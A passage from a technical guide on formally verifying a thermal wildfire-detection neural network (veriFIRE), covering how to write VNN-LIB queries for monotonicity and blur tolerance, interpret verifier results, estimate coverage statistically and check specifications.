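| Probabilities | None in VNN-LIB; NNV and n2v can give probabilistic guarantees about sampled inputs | Measure on a representative sample |
| Behaviour over time | A few fixed steps in VNN-LIB 2.0; control loops in CORA and NNV | Check one step, or one pair of frames, at a time |
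| What an image shows | No definition; a second network can stand in for one | Start from images with known content |
| All possible backgrounds | None | Write one query for each recorded background |
| Variable lists of boxes | Outputs of fixed size only | State the property about the candidates before the removal step |
| "For every ... there is ..." | None in a single VNN-LIB query; Vehicle rejects it | Fix one of the quantities in advance |

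## Rewriting the property as a query a verifier accepts

The veriFIRE properties concern the strength, position and blur of a fire. A VNN-LIB query on the detector has variables for its 1,250 pixel values but none for these quantities. The veriFIRE team therefore built a new network for each background. Its inputs are the physical quantities, its first layers compute the image from them, and its remaining layers are the detector.

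### A layer that plants the fire

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Planting a fire of strength s in a background b works the same way, so a single layer can do it:

L(s) = b + s·t.

The layer's only input, s, is the intensity factor called α in the properties. The layer's weights are the target pattern t, and its constants are the background. For veriFIRE, the layer has 1,250 outputs, and the 625 weights for the earlier frame are zero because planting changes only the later frame.

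The detector f follows with its weights unchanged, so the combined network f(L(s)) returns the score of the planted fire at strength s. This step involves no approximation, because each s gives one image on the line segment for that background and target, and each image on the segment comes from one s. A proof for every s from 1 to 2 therefore covers the whole segment. This requires a separate network file for each of the 2,011 background-target pairs, with 2,500 extra numbers in each file.

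The alternative is to keep the pixels as inputs and give each one a lower and an upper bound. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, MetaRoom, that does this for images from a moving indoor camera. One number describes the movement, but the specification bounds all 5,376 pixel values separately. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Separate bounds work much worse for a fire that doubles in strength, as a small example shows.

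### A detector with two pixels

Suppose that an image has only two pixels, p₁ and p₂. The background is (0.2, 0.1), the target pattern is (1, 2), and the detector's score is

2·ReLU(p₁) − 2·ReLU(p₂ − 3).

The second term lowers the score when p₂ is very bright, which a detector might learn if most very bright spots in its training data were not fires. The planting layer gives p₁ = 0.2 + s and p₂ = 0.1 + 2s, so the combined network computes

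2·ReLU(0.2 + s) − 2·ReLU(2s − 2.9).

For s between 1 and 2, the first ReLU is always on, and the second turns on at s = 1.45. The score is therefore 0.4 + 2s up to that point and 6.2 − 2s after it.

| s | p₁ | p₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.45 | 1.65 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.95 | 2.15 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Anchored monotonicity fails for every s above 1.9, because the score falls below the baseline score of 2.4. But if the threshold τ is 2.0, the detector still finds the fire at every strength, because its lowest score is 2.2.

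With separate pixel bounds, p₁ would range from 1.2 to 2.2 and p₂ from 2.1 to 4.1. These ranges include the image (1.2, 4.1), where the first pixel is as bright as in the baseline fire and the second is as bright as in the doubled fire. No value of s produces this image, but its score is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, so a verifier would report a missed fire.

Having a single input also makes the search easier. For s from 1 to 2, a verifier that uses only intervals bounds the score between 0.2 and 4.4, which is too loose to prove detection. If it splits the range into ten pieces of width 0.1, the smallest lower bound across the pieces is exactly 2.0, which is enough to prove it.

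### The two intensity queries

To write the anchored monotonicity query, the team first runs the combined network at s = 1 to get the baseline score. The query then describes a stronger fire with a lower score:

```
(assert (>= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (< Y0 2.4))
```

The result is SAT, and a verifier could return X0 = 2 as a counterexample, with a score of 2.2.

For detection preservation, only the last line changes:

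```
(assert (< Y0 2.0))
```

The result is UNSAT. The team needs this query only for pairs whose baseline score reaches τ, as 2.4 does here.

Each pair has its own baseline, so the anchored query needs a different number in each file. The team could avoid this by subtracting the baseline from the constant in the detector's last layer. The output would then be the score minus the baseline, and the last line would be "(assert (< Y0 0.0))" for all 2,011 pairs.

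### Equality at the baseline

The "<" in the anchored query is easy to get wrong. Someone might write the violation as "score at most 2.4":

```
(assert (<= Y0 2.4))
```

The baseline fire meets this condition, because s = 1 is in the range and its score is exactly 2.4. The verifier can therefore return SAT with s = 1 for any detector, even one whose score rises throughout the range.

In the 2026 *veriFIRE* paper, the verifier returned UNSAT for 1,134 pairs, so the team must have avoided this problem, but the paper doesn't say whether they used a strict inequality or allowed a small drop in score.

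A strict inequality is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round. If the query file gives the baseline as 2.4 and the network returns 2.3999998 when the verifier runs it at s = 1, then s = 1 is a counterexample again. Computing the baseline with the combined network, in the same software that checks the counterexamples, reduces this risk. Some verifiers also can't read strict inequalities. Agate, for example, couldn't in 2026.

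The 2026 competition changed its rules on such borderline cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the allowed set. In the two-pixel example, an input tolerance of 0.0001 would admit s = 0.9999, a slightly weaker fire with a score of 2.3998. The new rules allow no tolerance on the input. If the output misses the stated violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't overrule another tool's proof. A tool that answered the strict query with s = 1 would therefore get full points even if the detector satisfies the property.

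A margin avoids these problems. With a margin of 0.1, the last line becomes

```
(assert (<= Y0 2.3))
```

The baseline fire no longer meets the condition, and counterexamples start at s = 1.95 instead of just above 1.9. The margin should be well above the rounding error and below any drop in score that would matter to the user.

A margin can also let a verifier finish. Suppose a network computes 3·ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), which equals 2s for positive s, and the baseline is s = 1, where the score is 2. On the piece from 1 to 1 + w, a verifier that uses only intervals gets a lower bound of 3 − (1 + w) = 2 − w. This is below 2 for every positive w, so the verifier can't prove the strict property on the piece next to the baseline, however small that piece is. With a margin of 0.1, the lower bound only has to reach 1.9, which it does on any piece narrower than 0.1.

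Adding a margin weakens the property, so it no longer implies that detection is preserved for every fire. If the baseline score is 2.05 and τ is 2.0, a stronger fire could score 1.96 without violating the property, and the detector would miss it. The implication still holds when the baseline score is at least τ plus the margin. For other pairs, the team also needs to run the detection query.

Detection queries don't have the same problem, because they compare the score with a fixed threshold. Writing "at most 2.0" instead of "below 2.0" adds only images that score exactly 2.0. That makes the property slightly stricter than necessary, which is safe.

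### Removing a final sigmoid

Many detectors end with a sigmoid, a function that turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper lists the detector's layers but doesn't say whether it ends this way. A sigmoid is a curve, so a verifier has to approximate it, and some verifiers can't handle it at all. The query doesn't need it, because a larger z always gives a larger score. The score reaches τ exactly when

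z ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

A threshold of 0.5 on the score becomes 0 on z, and a threshold of 0.9 becomes about 2.2. If the two-pixel detector ended with a sigmoid and had a threshold of 0.881, its query could leave out the sigmoid and use a threshold of 2.0 on z. A detector with two outputs, "fire" and "no fire", often ends with a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. The same formula works if z is the "fire" value minus the "no fire" value, both taken before the softmax.

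Monotonicity carries over unchanged, since one score is lower than another exactly when its z is lower. A margin doesn't, because the same drop in z lowers the score by different amounts. When z falls from 2.4 to 2.3, the score drops by 0.008, but when z falls from 0 to −0.1, it drops by 0.025. To allow a drop of 0.1 in the score, the team would have to convert the lowest permitted score to a limit on z. For example, a baseline of z = 2.4 gives a score of 0.917, so the lowest permitted score is 0.817 and the limit on z is about 1.49.

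Rounding can also make the query stricter than the deployed detector. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for both z = 20 and z = 30. A drop in z from 30 to 20 would violate monotonicity in the query, but the user would see the same score.

Removing the sigmoid normally means editing the network file. In VNN-LIB 2.0, however, a query can refer to a value inside the network, so the team could leave the file unchanged and constrain the sigmoid's input if its verifier supports this feature.

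### Full monotonicity with two copies

Checking full monotonicity requires two runs of the detector, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can declare directly. For verifiers that read only version 1.0, the team can put two copies of the combined network in one file.

The merged network has two inputs, a and b, each between 1 and 2. It has to put them in order, and a single ReLU is enough for this:

r = ReLU(a − b), stronger = b + r, weaker = a − r.

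If a = 1.8 and b = 1.2, then r = 0.6, the stronger fire is 1.8 and the weaker one is 1.2. Swapping a and b gives r = 0 and the same result. One copy of f(L(s)) scores the stronger fire, the other scores the weaker one, and a final layer subtracts the second score from the first. A violation is a negative output:

```
(assert (>= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (>= X1 1.0))
(assert (<= X1 2.0))
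(assert (< Y0 0.0))
```

The result for the two-pixel detector is SAT. The inputs 1.6 and 1.5 give scores of 3.0 and 3.2, so the output is −0.2, although both fires score well above the baseline. The score drops most between inputs 1.45 and 2, from 3.3 to 2.2, which gives an output of −1.1.

Joining copies of a program in this way is called self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains that a counterexample is then a pair of runs. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) generalize the method for existing verifiers. A small network in front generates the inputs to compare, each input goes to its own copy of the original network, and a small network at the end returns a number that is negative when the property fails. They build both small networks by hand to make them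 exact, and prove that the merged network satisfies its property if and only if the original satisfies the comparison. They hadn't yet tested the method on a verifier.

Their monotonicity example also shows that such a specification can easily demand too much. It requires one chosen input to be no larger in the first run than in the second, but lets all the other inputs differ freely. Two images with the same value for the chosen input meet this condition in either order, so the network must give them the same score. A network could do this only by ignoring every other input. The wildfire query avoids the mistake because both copies contain the same background and target, so the two images can differ only in fire strength.

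The merged file has twice as many hidden units, about 79,000 instead of 39,500 for the veriFIRE detector. It also makes equality a bigger problem, because the two scores are equal whenever a = b, whereas in the anchored query they are necessarily equal only at s = 1.

Suppose a verifier calculates a separate range for each copy's score. On a small square where a and b both lie between 1.2 and 1.2 + w, the two-pixel detector's score can vary by 2w. The verifier must allow for an output as low as −2w, even though the score is rising and the true output is never negative. It can't prove the strict property on this square, however small w is. It can prove the property with a margin of 0.1, but only if w is at most 0.05. Covering the line a = b from 1 to 1.45 would take nine such squares, and the verifier would have to cover the rest of the region too. The anchored query needs only one piece over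 the same range of strengths. Verifiers that track how both outputs depend on the inputs can do better.

The team might need a second copy even for anchored monotonicity if it added another parameter. For example, the planting layer could take a brightness change d and add it to every pixel:

L(s, d) = b + s·t + d.

This is still a single linear layer. But if d ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the baseline score in the two-pixel example ranges from 2.2 to 2.6, so the query can't use a single number for it. A second copy could calculate the baseline score for each d. Detection preservation would still need only one copy, because the detector finds the baseline fire at every d in this range and τ doesn't change.

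### Putting the blur function into the network

Blur tolerance has four parameters: the fire's position (u, v), the amount of blur σ and the intensity I. A linear layer can't compute the blurred patch, because the manufacturer's blur function is non-linear. Multiplying the result by I is also non-linear, since both factors vary.

The veriFIRE team trained a surrogate network, B, to do both steps. The team sampled values for the four parameters, calculated the corresponding patches with the manufacturer's function, and trained B to reproduce them. B has four inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, and 25 outputs, one for each pixel of the 5 × 5 patch. It has 18,521 weights and biases, about a fifth as many as the detector.

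A fixed linear layer, E, then inserts the patch into the background. Its constants are the 1,250 background values, and its weights copy each of the 25 patch values to the matching pixel at the centre of the later frame. The layer needs 31,250 weights, but all except 25 of them are zero. The complete network is

g(u, v, σ, I) = f(E(B(u, v, σ, I))).

The query has two bounds for each parameter and one line for the violation. The manufacturer's ranges are confidential, so the limits on blur and intensity below are invented, as is the threshold:

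```
(assert (>= X0 -0.5))
(assert (<= X0 0.5))
(assert (>= X1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X1 0.5))
(assert (>= X2 0.5))
(assert (<= X2 0.7))
(assert (>= X3 20.0))
(assert (<= X3 80.0))
(assert (< Y0 2.0))
```

X0 and X1 are the position, X2 is the blur and X3 is the intensity. UNSAT means the detector finds every such fire on this background, as long as the surrogate's patches are right.

Most of the image is constant in this query, which reduces the verifier's work. The detector's first layer computes each output position from a 3 × 3 group of pixels, so the patch can affect only a 7 × 7 area of that layer's 23 × 23 output. With 64 values at each position, only 3,136 of the layer's 33,856 values can change, and the verifier can calculate the others once.

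The insertion layer has to list the pixels in the order the detector takes its input. If someone swaps the two frames, the fire appears in the earlier one, and the verifier analyses the wrong images without reporting an error. Running the complete network on a few parameter values and comparing its images with the simulator's would reveal the mistake.

### Allowing for the surrogate's error

The planting and insertion layers are exact, but the surrogate is an approximation. The team checked it on a validation set, a sample of parameter values kept out of training. According to the 2026 *veriFIRE* paper, the training and validation errors were below the sensor's noise floor, so the team treated them as negligible.

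This shows that the error is small in physical terms, but the error could still change a result. The query adds no noise to the recorded background, so a proof can hold with zero margin. If the surrogate's fire scores exactly τ, even a tiny error in the patch could hide the fact that the real fire scores below τ.

A validation set also can't bound the error for every combination of parameters, just as Monte Carlo tests of the detector can miss its worst case. The region where each of the four parameters is within a tenth of its range from a given extreme makes up 0.01% of the parameter space, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one case from it.

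If the team knew a limit ε that held everywhere, it could add the error to the query. The network would get 25 more inputs, one for each pixel of the patch, each between −ε and ε. It would add them to the surrogate's output before inserting the patch:

f(E(B(u, v, σ, I) + e)).

The true patch differs from the surrogate's by at most ε in each pixel, so some allowed choice of e reproduces it exactly. An UNSAT result would therefore prove blur tolerance for the manufacturer's function itself.

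In the two-pixel example, suppose a surrogate supplies the fire's two pixel values and each could be wrong by up to 0.05. The worst case is the fire at s = 2 with the first pixel 0.05 too dark and the second 0.05 too bright. The image is then (2.15, 4.15) and the score is 4.3 − 2.3 = 2.0, which still reaches the threshold. With errors of up to 0.06, the lowest score would be 1.96, and the verifier would find a missed fire.

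Adding 25 inputs would make the blur query harder to solve. Keeping the four inputs and raising the threshold takes less computation. If an error of ε in every pixel can change the score by at most K·ε, the team can prove that every fire image from the surrogate scores at least τ + K·ε. In the example, K is 4 because each pixel changes the score by at most twice its own change. The raised threshold is 2.0 + 4 × 0.05 = 2.2, which the detector just reaches. For a real network, a value of K that covers every image may be so large that the detector can't reach the raised threshold.

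Either method needs a value for ε that holds over the whole range. The team could measure the error on a grid and then limit how much it can change between grid points. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1 and 101 grid points along each, there would be 101⁴, or about 104 million, combinations to check. No combination would be more than 0.005 from a grid point in any parameter. If the error can change by at most M per unit along each parameter, the limit is

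ε = (largest error on the grid) + 4 × 0.005 × M.

The team could calculate the surrogate's part of M from its weights. For the blur function's part, the team would need either a formula or a guarantee from the manufacturer about how quickly the function changes. The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper lists a systematic way to verify the surrogate as future work.

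## Running the queries and reading the results

The veriFIRE team used α,β-CROWN to run one query for each background crop. Each monotonicity query ran on one CPU, and each blur query ran on one GPU with a four-hour limit.

| | Anchored monotonicity, α from 1 to 2 | Blur tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Proved (UNSAT) | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Refuted (SAT) | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Undecided (timeout) | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
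| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 43.5 s |

The monotonicity queries took 226 seconds on average, and all of them finished within five minutes. The difference in difficulty between them and the blur queries is probably even larger than the difference in times, because only the blur queries had a GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that α,β-CROWN can use a GPU to compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once.

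### The 877 refuted monotonicity queries

On 877 pairs, the verifier found a stronger fire that scored below the baseline fire, though the detector may still have detected it. The team's 2026 paper doesn't report how large the drops were or how many crossed the threshold τ.

Anchored monotonicity implies detection preservation, so detection preservation holds on at least the 1,134 proved pairs and possibly on every other pair. A detected fire therefore stays detected on between 56.4% and 100% of pairs, which leaves the clients' question largely open.

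The team could narrow this range with little compute, because these queries have only one free number. Planting the fire at 1,001 evenly spaced strengths on each of the 877 backgrounds takes about 878,000 runs of the detector, which is manageable for a network of this size. Any run that scores below τ on a pair whose baseline fire was detected is a lost detection. The pairs that pass would still need the detection query, because a grid can miss a narrow dip in the score between two points. At 226 seconds each, even 877 such queries would take 55 hours of CPU time.

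Some of the 877 counterexamples could also come from rounding. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on queries whose correct answers they had already proved. They found several numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in popular tools. The anchored queries are vulnerable to tolerance problems because the baseline fire lies exactly on the limit. Running each counterexample through the deployed detector would expose the false ones. The team could check the proofs by repeating a random sample with a different verifier.

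### Blur tolerance on 27% to 89% of crops

Every counterexample to a blur query is a missed fire if the surrogate's patch is accurate. To check this, the team can compute the patch from the counterexample's four values with the manufacturer's own function and run the detector on it once. If the fire's intensity is close to I₀, the detector may have missed it because the minimum intensity was set too low.

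Because 1,251 queries are undecided, blur tolerance could hold on as few as 548 crops or as many as 548 + 1,251 = 1,799, which is between 27% and 89% of the total. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also treats a network's robustness over a dataset as an interval that narrows with better verification of each input.

Leaving out the undecided queries would give 548 / 760, or 72%. Using that figure means assuming that the undecided crops would divide in the same way as the decided ones, but the solving times suggest otherwise. Counterexamples took less than a minute to find on average, while proofs took 2 hours and 14 minutes. If the remaining crops had counterexamples equally easy to find, the verifier would have found most of them early. Many of the undecided properties may therefore be true but slow to prove.

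This is only weak evidence, because a counterexample may occupy a tiny part of the allowed ranges. Verifiers usually look for one by adjusting an input step by step towards a violation, and this search can miss it. Without such a search, a verifier can miss even ordinary counterexamples. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose optimisation solver without this kind of search, and most of the queries they expected to be SAT timed out.

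Troxell and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP treats a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample, even when tools time out. A competition needs some rule for scoring such cases, but a fire service shouldn't count a timeout as a pass.

The team could get a better estimate by settling a random sample of the undecided queries, however long each one takes. Suppose it settled 100 of them and proved 70. The estimated share of all crops with blur tolerance would be

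0.273 + 0.622 × 0.70 ≈ 0.71,

with a margin of about 6 percentage points. All 100 would have to be settled, because dropping the hardest ones would bring back the same bias.

### Discrepancies in the blur figures

The team's paper mentions 1,698 blur queries on a subset of the backgrounds when describing the experiment, but reports results for 2,011. The counts for the three outcomes add up to 2,011, and the reported average time also matches that number. The smaller figure may describe an earlier run, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

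The average time itself is misleading. The paper reports 2,188 seconds over all blur queries, which is what the calculation gives if each timeout counts as zero seconds:

(212 × 43.5 + 548 × 8,014 + 1,251 × 0) / 2,011 ≈ 2,188.

If each timeout counts as the full four hours (14,400 seconds), the average is about 11,150 seconds, or just over three hours. In total, the blur queries would have taken about 6,200 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for queries that remained undecided. The monotonicity queries took 126 CPU-hours. A team planning its own experiment should use these totals to estimate its computing time, especially since it will have to repeat the queries after retraining the detector.

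### From recorded crops to unseen ones

Each proof covers only one crop. But if the recorded crops are a representative sample of those the detector will process in service, the share of proved crops is an estimate of how often the property will hold there.

For monotonicity, that share is 56.4%. If the 2,011 crops were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 2,011) ≈ 0.022,

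or 2.2 percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 54.2% and 58.6%.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a more cautious formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies to other networks. If s of m sampled inputs have a proof, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the share in the whole population is at least

s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / (2m)).

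With m = 2,011 and ψ = 0.05, the second term is 0.030. The formula gives lower bounds of 53.4% for monotonicity and 24.2% for blur tolerance.

Both calculations require independent crops, but crops from the same flight are not independent because they share weather, time of day and sensor, and often similar ground. If the detector handles one crop of sunlit rock badly, it will probably handle the next one badly too, so the second crop adds little information.

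A standard correction divides the number of crops by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of crops per flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. Suppose the 2,011 crops came from 40 flights, about 50 from each, and ρ was 0.2. The divisor would be 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the crops would carry as much information as 186 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 2.2 to 7.1 points. If all the crops from a flight gave the same result, there would effectively be only 40 observations, and the margin would be about 15 points.

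The team can estimate ρ by calculating the proved share for each flight and measuring how much these shares vary. It should then report the number of flights along with the number of crops.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) extends the idea by checking local robustness at a large enough sample of points to derive a probabilistic guarantee for the whole network. Such a guarantee is most useful when nearly every check succeeds. Because 44% of the monotonicity queries were refuted, the team could guarantee only that the property holds a little more than half the time.

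If the proofs were concentrated on cool, even ground, the team could make a narrower and perhaps more useful claim about that kind of background alone. It would have to test the claim on crops from new flights, because a group chosen for its good results will always look good on the data used to choose it. As with the satellite detector, 59 independent successes without a failure would support a claim of more than 95%.

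### What to do with a counterexample

The veriFIRE team examines its counterexamples to find out which background textures or target patterns cause the failures, then chooses new training data accordingly. If many failures involved fires next to a warm road, for instance, the team could insert more fires of different strengths along roads in the training images. Adding only the counterexamples themselves might teach the network to handle those images and little else.

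*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that automated this cycle for a spacecraft docking system. A program trained a network to certify that the controller was safe, and a verifier searched for violations. The program then added any violations to the training data and retrained the network. The whole process generated 680 queries.

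Retraining changes the detector's weights, so the old proofs no longer apply and the team has to run every query again. Some of the earlier work may still save time. Bosman and colleagues reused the search tree from a query on one network as the solver's starting point for the same query on another. This reduced the average time by 64%, but of 133 queries, 54 became faster and 43 became slower. Their solver is also much simpler than α,β-CROWN, and they tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

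The proved share can rise after retraining because of chance rather than the new data. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of inputs with a robustness proof varies greatly from one seed to another. If the proved share rose from 56% to 62%, a different seed alone might have produced the same rise. The team should train several detectors with the new data and several without it, and compare the two groups on flights not used in the retraining.

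### What to do with an undecided query

The team's paper suggests that unresolved queries show where the detector is weak, but they may instead show the limits of the verifier. The team should find out why the queries timed out before retraining on these crops.

When a query times out, the verifier's records can help the team decide whether to run it for longer. As it runs, a verifier computes a lower bound on how far the output stays from a violation, and a positive bound proves the property. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded how this bound changed as α,β-CROWN split queries into ever smaller subproblems. On four of five image classifiers, the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths through the search, and on the fifth, the figure was 72%. If the bounds on the remaining subproblems were just below zero and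 still rising when time ran out, a longer run might finish the proof. If they were far below zero and had barely moved, the team should try something else.

One option is to divide the ranges of the physical quantities. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on the docking system, whose queries had four inputs, like the blur queries. When a query timed out, their program cut the widest range in half and ran each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long. It also kept a record of combinations of on and off units that the verifier had already ruled out, since these remain impossible in any smaller range. Of the 680 queries, 491 needed splitting, and the program solved them all in an average of 44 seconds. Without the record, it solved 489 and took 84 seconds on average. None of the docking queries ran for more than 20 minutes, so the blur queries will be harder, but with only four inputs the approach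 is worth trying.

If queries time out even on very small ranges, the cause may be the detector's design. A max-pooling layer follows each of its three convolutional layers and keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 group. The verifier has to allow for any of the four values being the largest, unless its bounds rule some out. A detector without max-pooling might be easier to verify, though the team would have to check that it still found as many fires.

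The team could also save time by using the similarity between crops. Bosman and colleagues reused work from one image on another and cut the average solving time by about 85%. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies similar inputs in groups instead of one at a time. Crops from the same flight are good candidates for both methods.

### How the result changes with the size of the range

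The percentage of queries a verifier proves depends heavily on the ranges in those queries. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier that checks image classifiers when a limited number of pixels can change by any amount. The verifier proved 99.8% of the candidate queries when three pixels could change and 98.8% when four could, but only 86.6% when five could.

For a single crop, a proof for one range also covers every narrower range inside it, and a counterexample in one range also refutes every wider range that contains it. As the range grows, the true answer can therefore change only once, from "holds" to "fails". Queries tend to time out near that point. When Bosman and colleagues increased the allowed pixel change in small steps, many of their 474 timeouts occurred there.

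The team could use this pattern to find, for each of its 877 refuted monotonicity queries, the largest α up to which the property holds, instead of checking only whether it holds up to α = 2. Halving the interval seven times would locate this value to within 0.01, and doing so for all 877 pairs would take about 385 CPU-hours if the queries remained as fast as before. The result might be that, on 80% of backgrounds, no score drops below baseline at up to 1.5 times the original intensity, which is more informative than a failure rate at α = 2. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, proposes this kind of summary for local robustness, with the largest safe pixel change for each image in place of α.

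The search won't always finish. Elsaleh and colleagues looked for the largest safe pixel change on 1,000 images of digits and found it to the required precision for only 185 of them within the time limit. For the others, a team can still report the largest range it proved safe and the smallest it refuted.

Narrowing a range until the query succeeds also has a drawback, because the proof then covers fewer fires. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing how much an input may vary, since very small ranges give trivial results and very large ones include unrealistic inputs. The team should decide in advance which fires and sensors matter to the client, and report any that the final ranges leave out.

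### Recording what was proved

For each query, the team should keep the exact network file, the crop, the ranges, the threshold, the verifier's version and the result. If it has split the ranges, it should record the result for each part. An invented record for the blur queries on one background might look like this:

| Intensity | Sensors with little blur | Sensors with more blur |
|---|---|---|
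| I₀ to 1.5 × I₀ | Proved | Refuted: a fire near a corner of its pixel |
| 1.5 × I₀ to I₁ | Proved | Undecided |

The verifier would refute the original query on this background. With the divided query, a client whose sensors all have little blur has a complete proof for this background. For the other sensors, the team has to investigate one missed fire and divide one range further.

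## Checking the specification and tying it back to the operational requirement

A verifier can give a correct answer to a query that describes the wrong fires or the wrong network. The veriFIRE team therefore has to check the specification before relying on the results. It must then work out which parts of the client's requirement the proofs support, and find other evidence for the rest.

### Detectors with known answers

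The cheapest check is to replace the real detector with one whose results the team already knows.

| Detector | Anchored monotonicity | Blur tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Always scores 1 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| Always scores 0 | UNSAT | SAT |
| The real detector f, inverted to 1 − f | SAT | SAT |

The last row assumes that the real score rises with the fire's strength, that τ is above 0.5, and that the real detector finds at least one of the fires. Any other result points to a particular mistake in the query files:

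- If the first two detectors swap results on blur tolerance, someone has written the output constraint the wrong way round.
- If a constant detector gives SAT on anchored monotonicity, the query treats an equal score as a violation.
- If both constant detectors give UNSAT on blur tolerance, the input set is probably empty.
- If the inverted detector gives UNSAT on anchored monotonicity, the score isn't rising at all. The weights of the planting layer may all be zero, in which case the real detector would pass without ever receiving a fire.

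Mavridou and colleagues automated a check of this kind for the formulas that NASA's FRET tool produces. For each of the 560 sentence patterns FRET accepts, their program generated small random models of a system, in which every step has a known probability. It listed every possible sequence of events in a model to determine whether the model met the requirement. A separate tool, PRISM, then evaluated FRET's formula on the same model, and any disagreement between the two results exposed a mistake.

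This check caught FRET's error with flight modes that never end. The researchers had described the end of the mode with the keyword "optional" when they needed "weak". With "optional", the requirement applies only if the mode eventually ends, while with "weak" it applies either way. If the aircraft stays in take-off mode for ever and the system misses every runway incursion, the correct formula is false but the faulty one is true. Mavridou and colleagues, who have experience with formal logic, say a person could easily miss the difference because the formulas look so similar.

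The veriFIRE team could do the same with invented detectors whose score curves are made of a few straight segments, like the two-pixel example. The lowest score on such a curve is always at an end or a corner, so a short script can find it without a verifier. Comparing the script's answers with the verifier's on several hundred random curves would test the whole process of writing and running queries.

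### Whether the input set contains real fires

Swapping two numbers in a query can produce a query that requires α to be at least 2 and at most 1. No fire meets both conditions, so the verifier returns UNSAT for any detector. To catch this error, the team can replace the line that describes the violation with one that is always true, such as "the score is at least −1,000". The result should then be SAT.

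A set that isn't empty may still leave out real fires. The team can test this with fires that the aircraft has recorded in flight. For each one, it subtracts the earlier frame from the later one to get the differences d₁ to d₂₅ in the 5 × 5 patch around the fire. It then looks for the position, blur and intensity within the allowed ranges that make this sum as small as possible:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − I·ψᵢ(u, v, σ))² / s².

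Here, s is the typical size of the noise in the difference between two frames. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, Q averages about 21 (25 pixels minus the four fitted numbers) and exceeds 33 for about one fire in 20. If it exceeds 33 much more often, real fires don't look like the planted ones. If many of the best fits lie at the edge of a range, that range is probably too narrow. The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper mentions laboratory measurements of the blur function, but neither veriFIRE paper reports a comparison with fires recorded in flight.

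Verification images can fail to match the stated scope, as happened in the ACTIONS satellite project. Its requirements exclude fires smaller than 30 × 30 m. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the team collecting the images chose fires whose longest side was either under 30 m or over 100 m. The small fires were therefore out of scope, and the images included none from the two middle size classes, which run from 30 to 90 m.

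### Replaying counterexamples

Replaying a counterexample in three steps does more than expose a false one, because the step at which the violation disappears shows where the fault is:

1. Run the network file that the verifier used. If the violation disappears here, it came from the verifier's numerical tolerance or a bug.
2. Replace the surrogate's patch with one from the manufacturer's blur function. If the violation disappears here, the surrogate is inaccurate.
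3. Run the deployed software on the aircraft's own type of computer. If the violation disappears only here, the deployed detector differs from the network file, and the proofs may not apply to it either.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated neural networks into C code and reran the counterexamples for properties that verifiers had refuted in an earlier competition. For 2 of the 208 properties, none of the counterexamples still caused a violation.

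The third replay can also reveal a mismatch in definitions. The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper describes a detection as a score that exceeds τ, but its formula for blur tolerance also accepts a score equal to τ. If the software follows the description, a fire that scores exactly τ satisfies the property without raising an alert. Such ties are rare, but they are more likely if a client's low false-alarm limit puts τ close to 1. According to the 2022 *veriFIRE* paper, the detector ends with a sigmoid. Just below 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so many different images can have the same score.

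Replaying counterexamples doesn't check the proofs, and nobody has proved a limit on the surrogate's error. The team should therefore also take some backgrounds that have a blur proof, add random fires from the manufacturer's function, and run the images through the deployed software. A single miss would show that the proof for that background doesn't carry over to the deployed software.

### Asking the engineers

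The engineers who wrote the requirement should then review the remaining counterexamples. For each one, they need to see the image, the fire's position and strength, and the score, and then decide whether the system should have raised an alert. If they say that no sensor could record the image, the input set is too wide. If they agree that the score fell but consider the drop acceptable, the property is too strict. If they would have wanted an alert, the fault is in the detector.

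| Fault in the specification | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong | Engineers see nothing wrong in the counterexamples | The score falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when τ is 0.5 |
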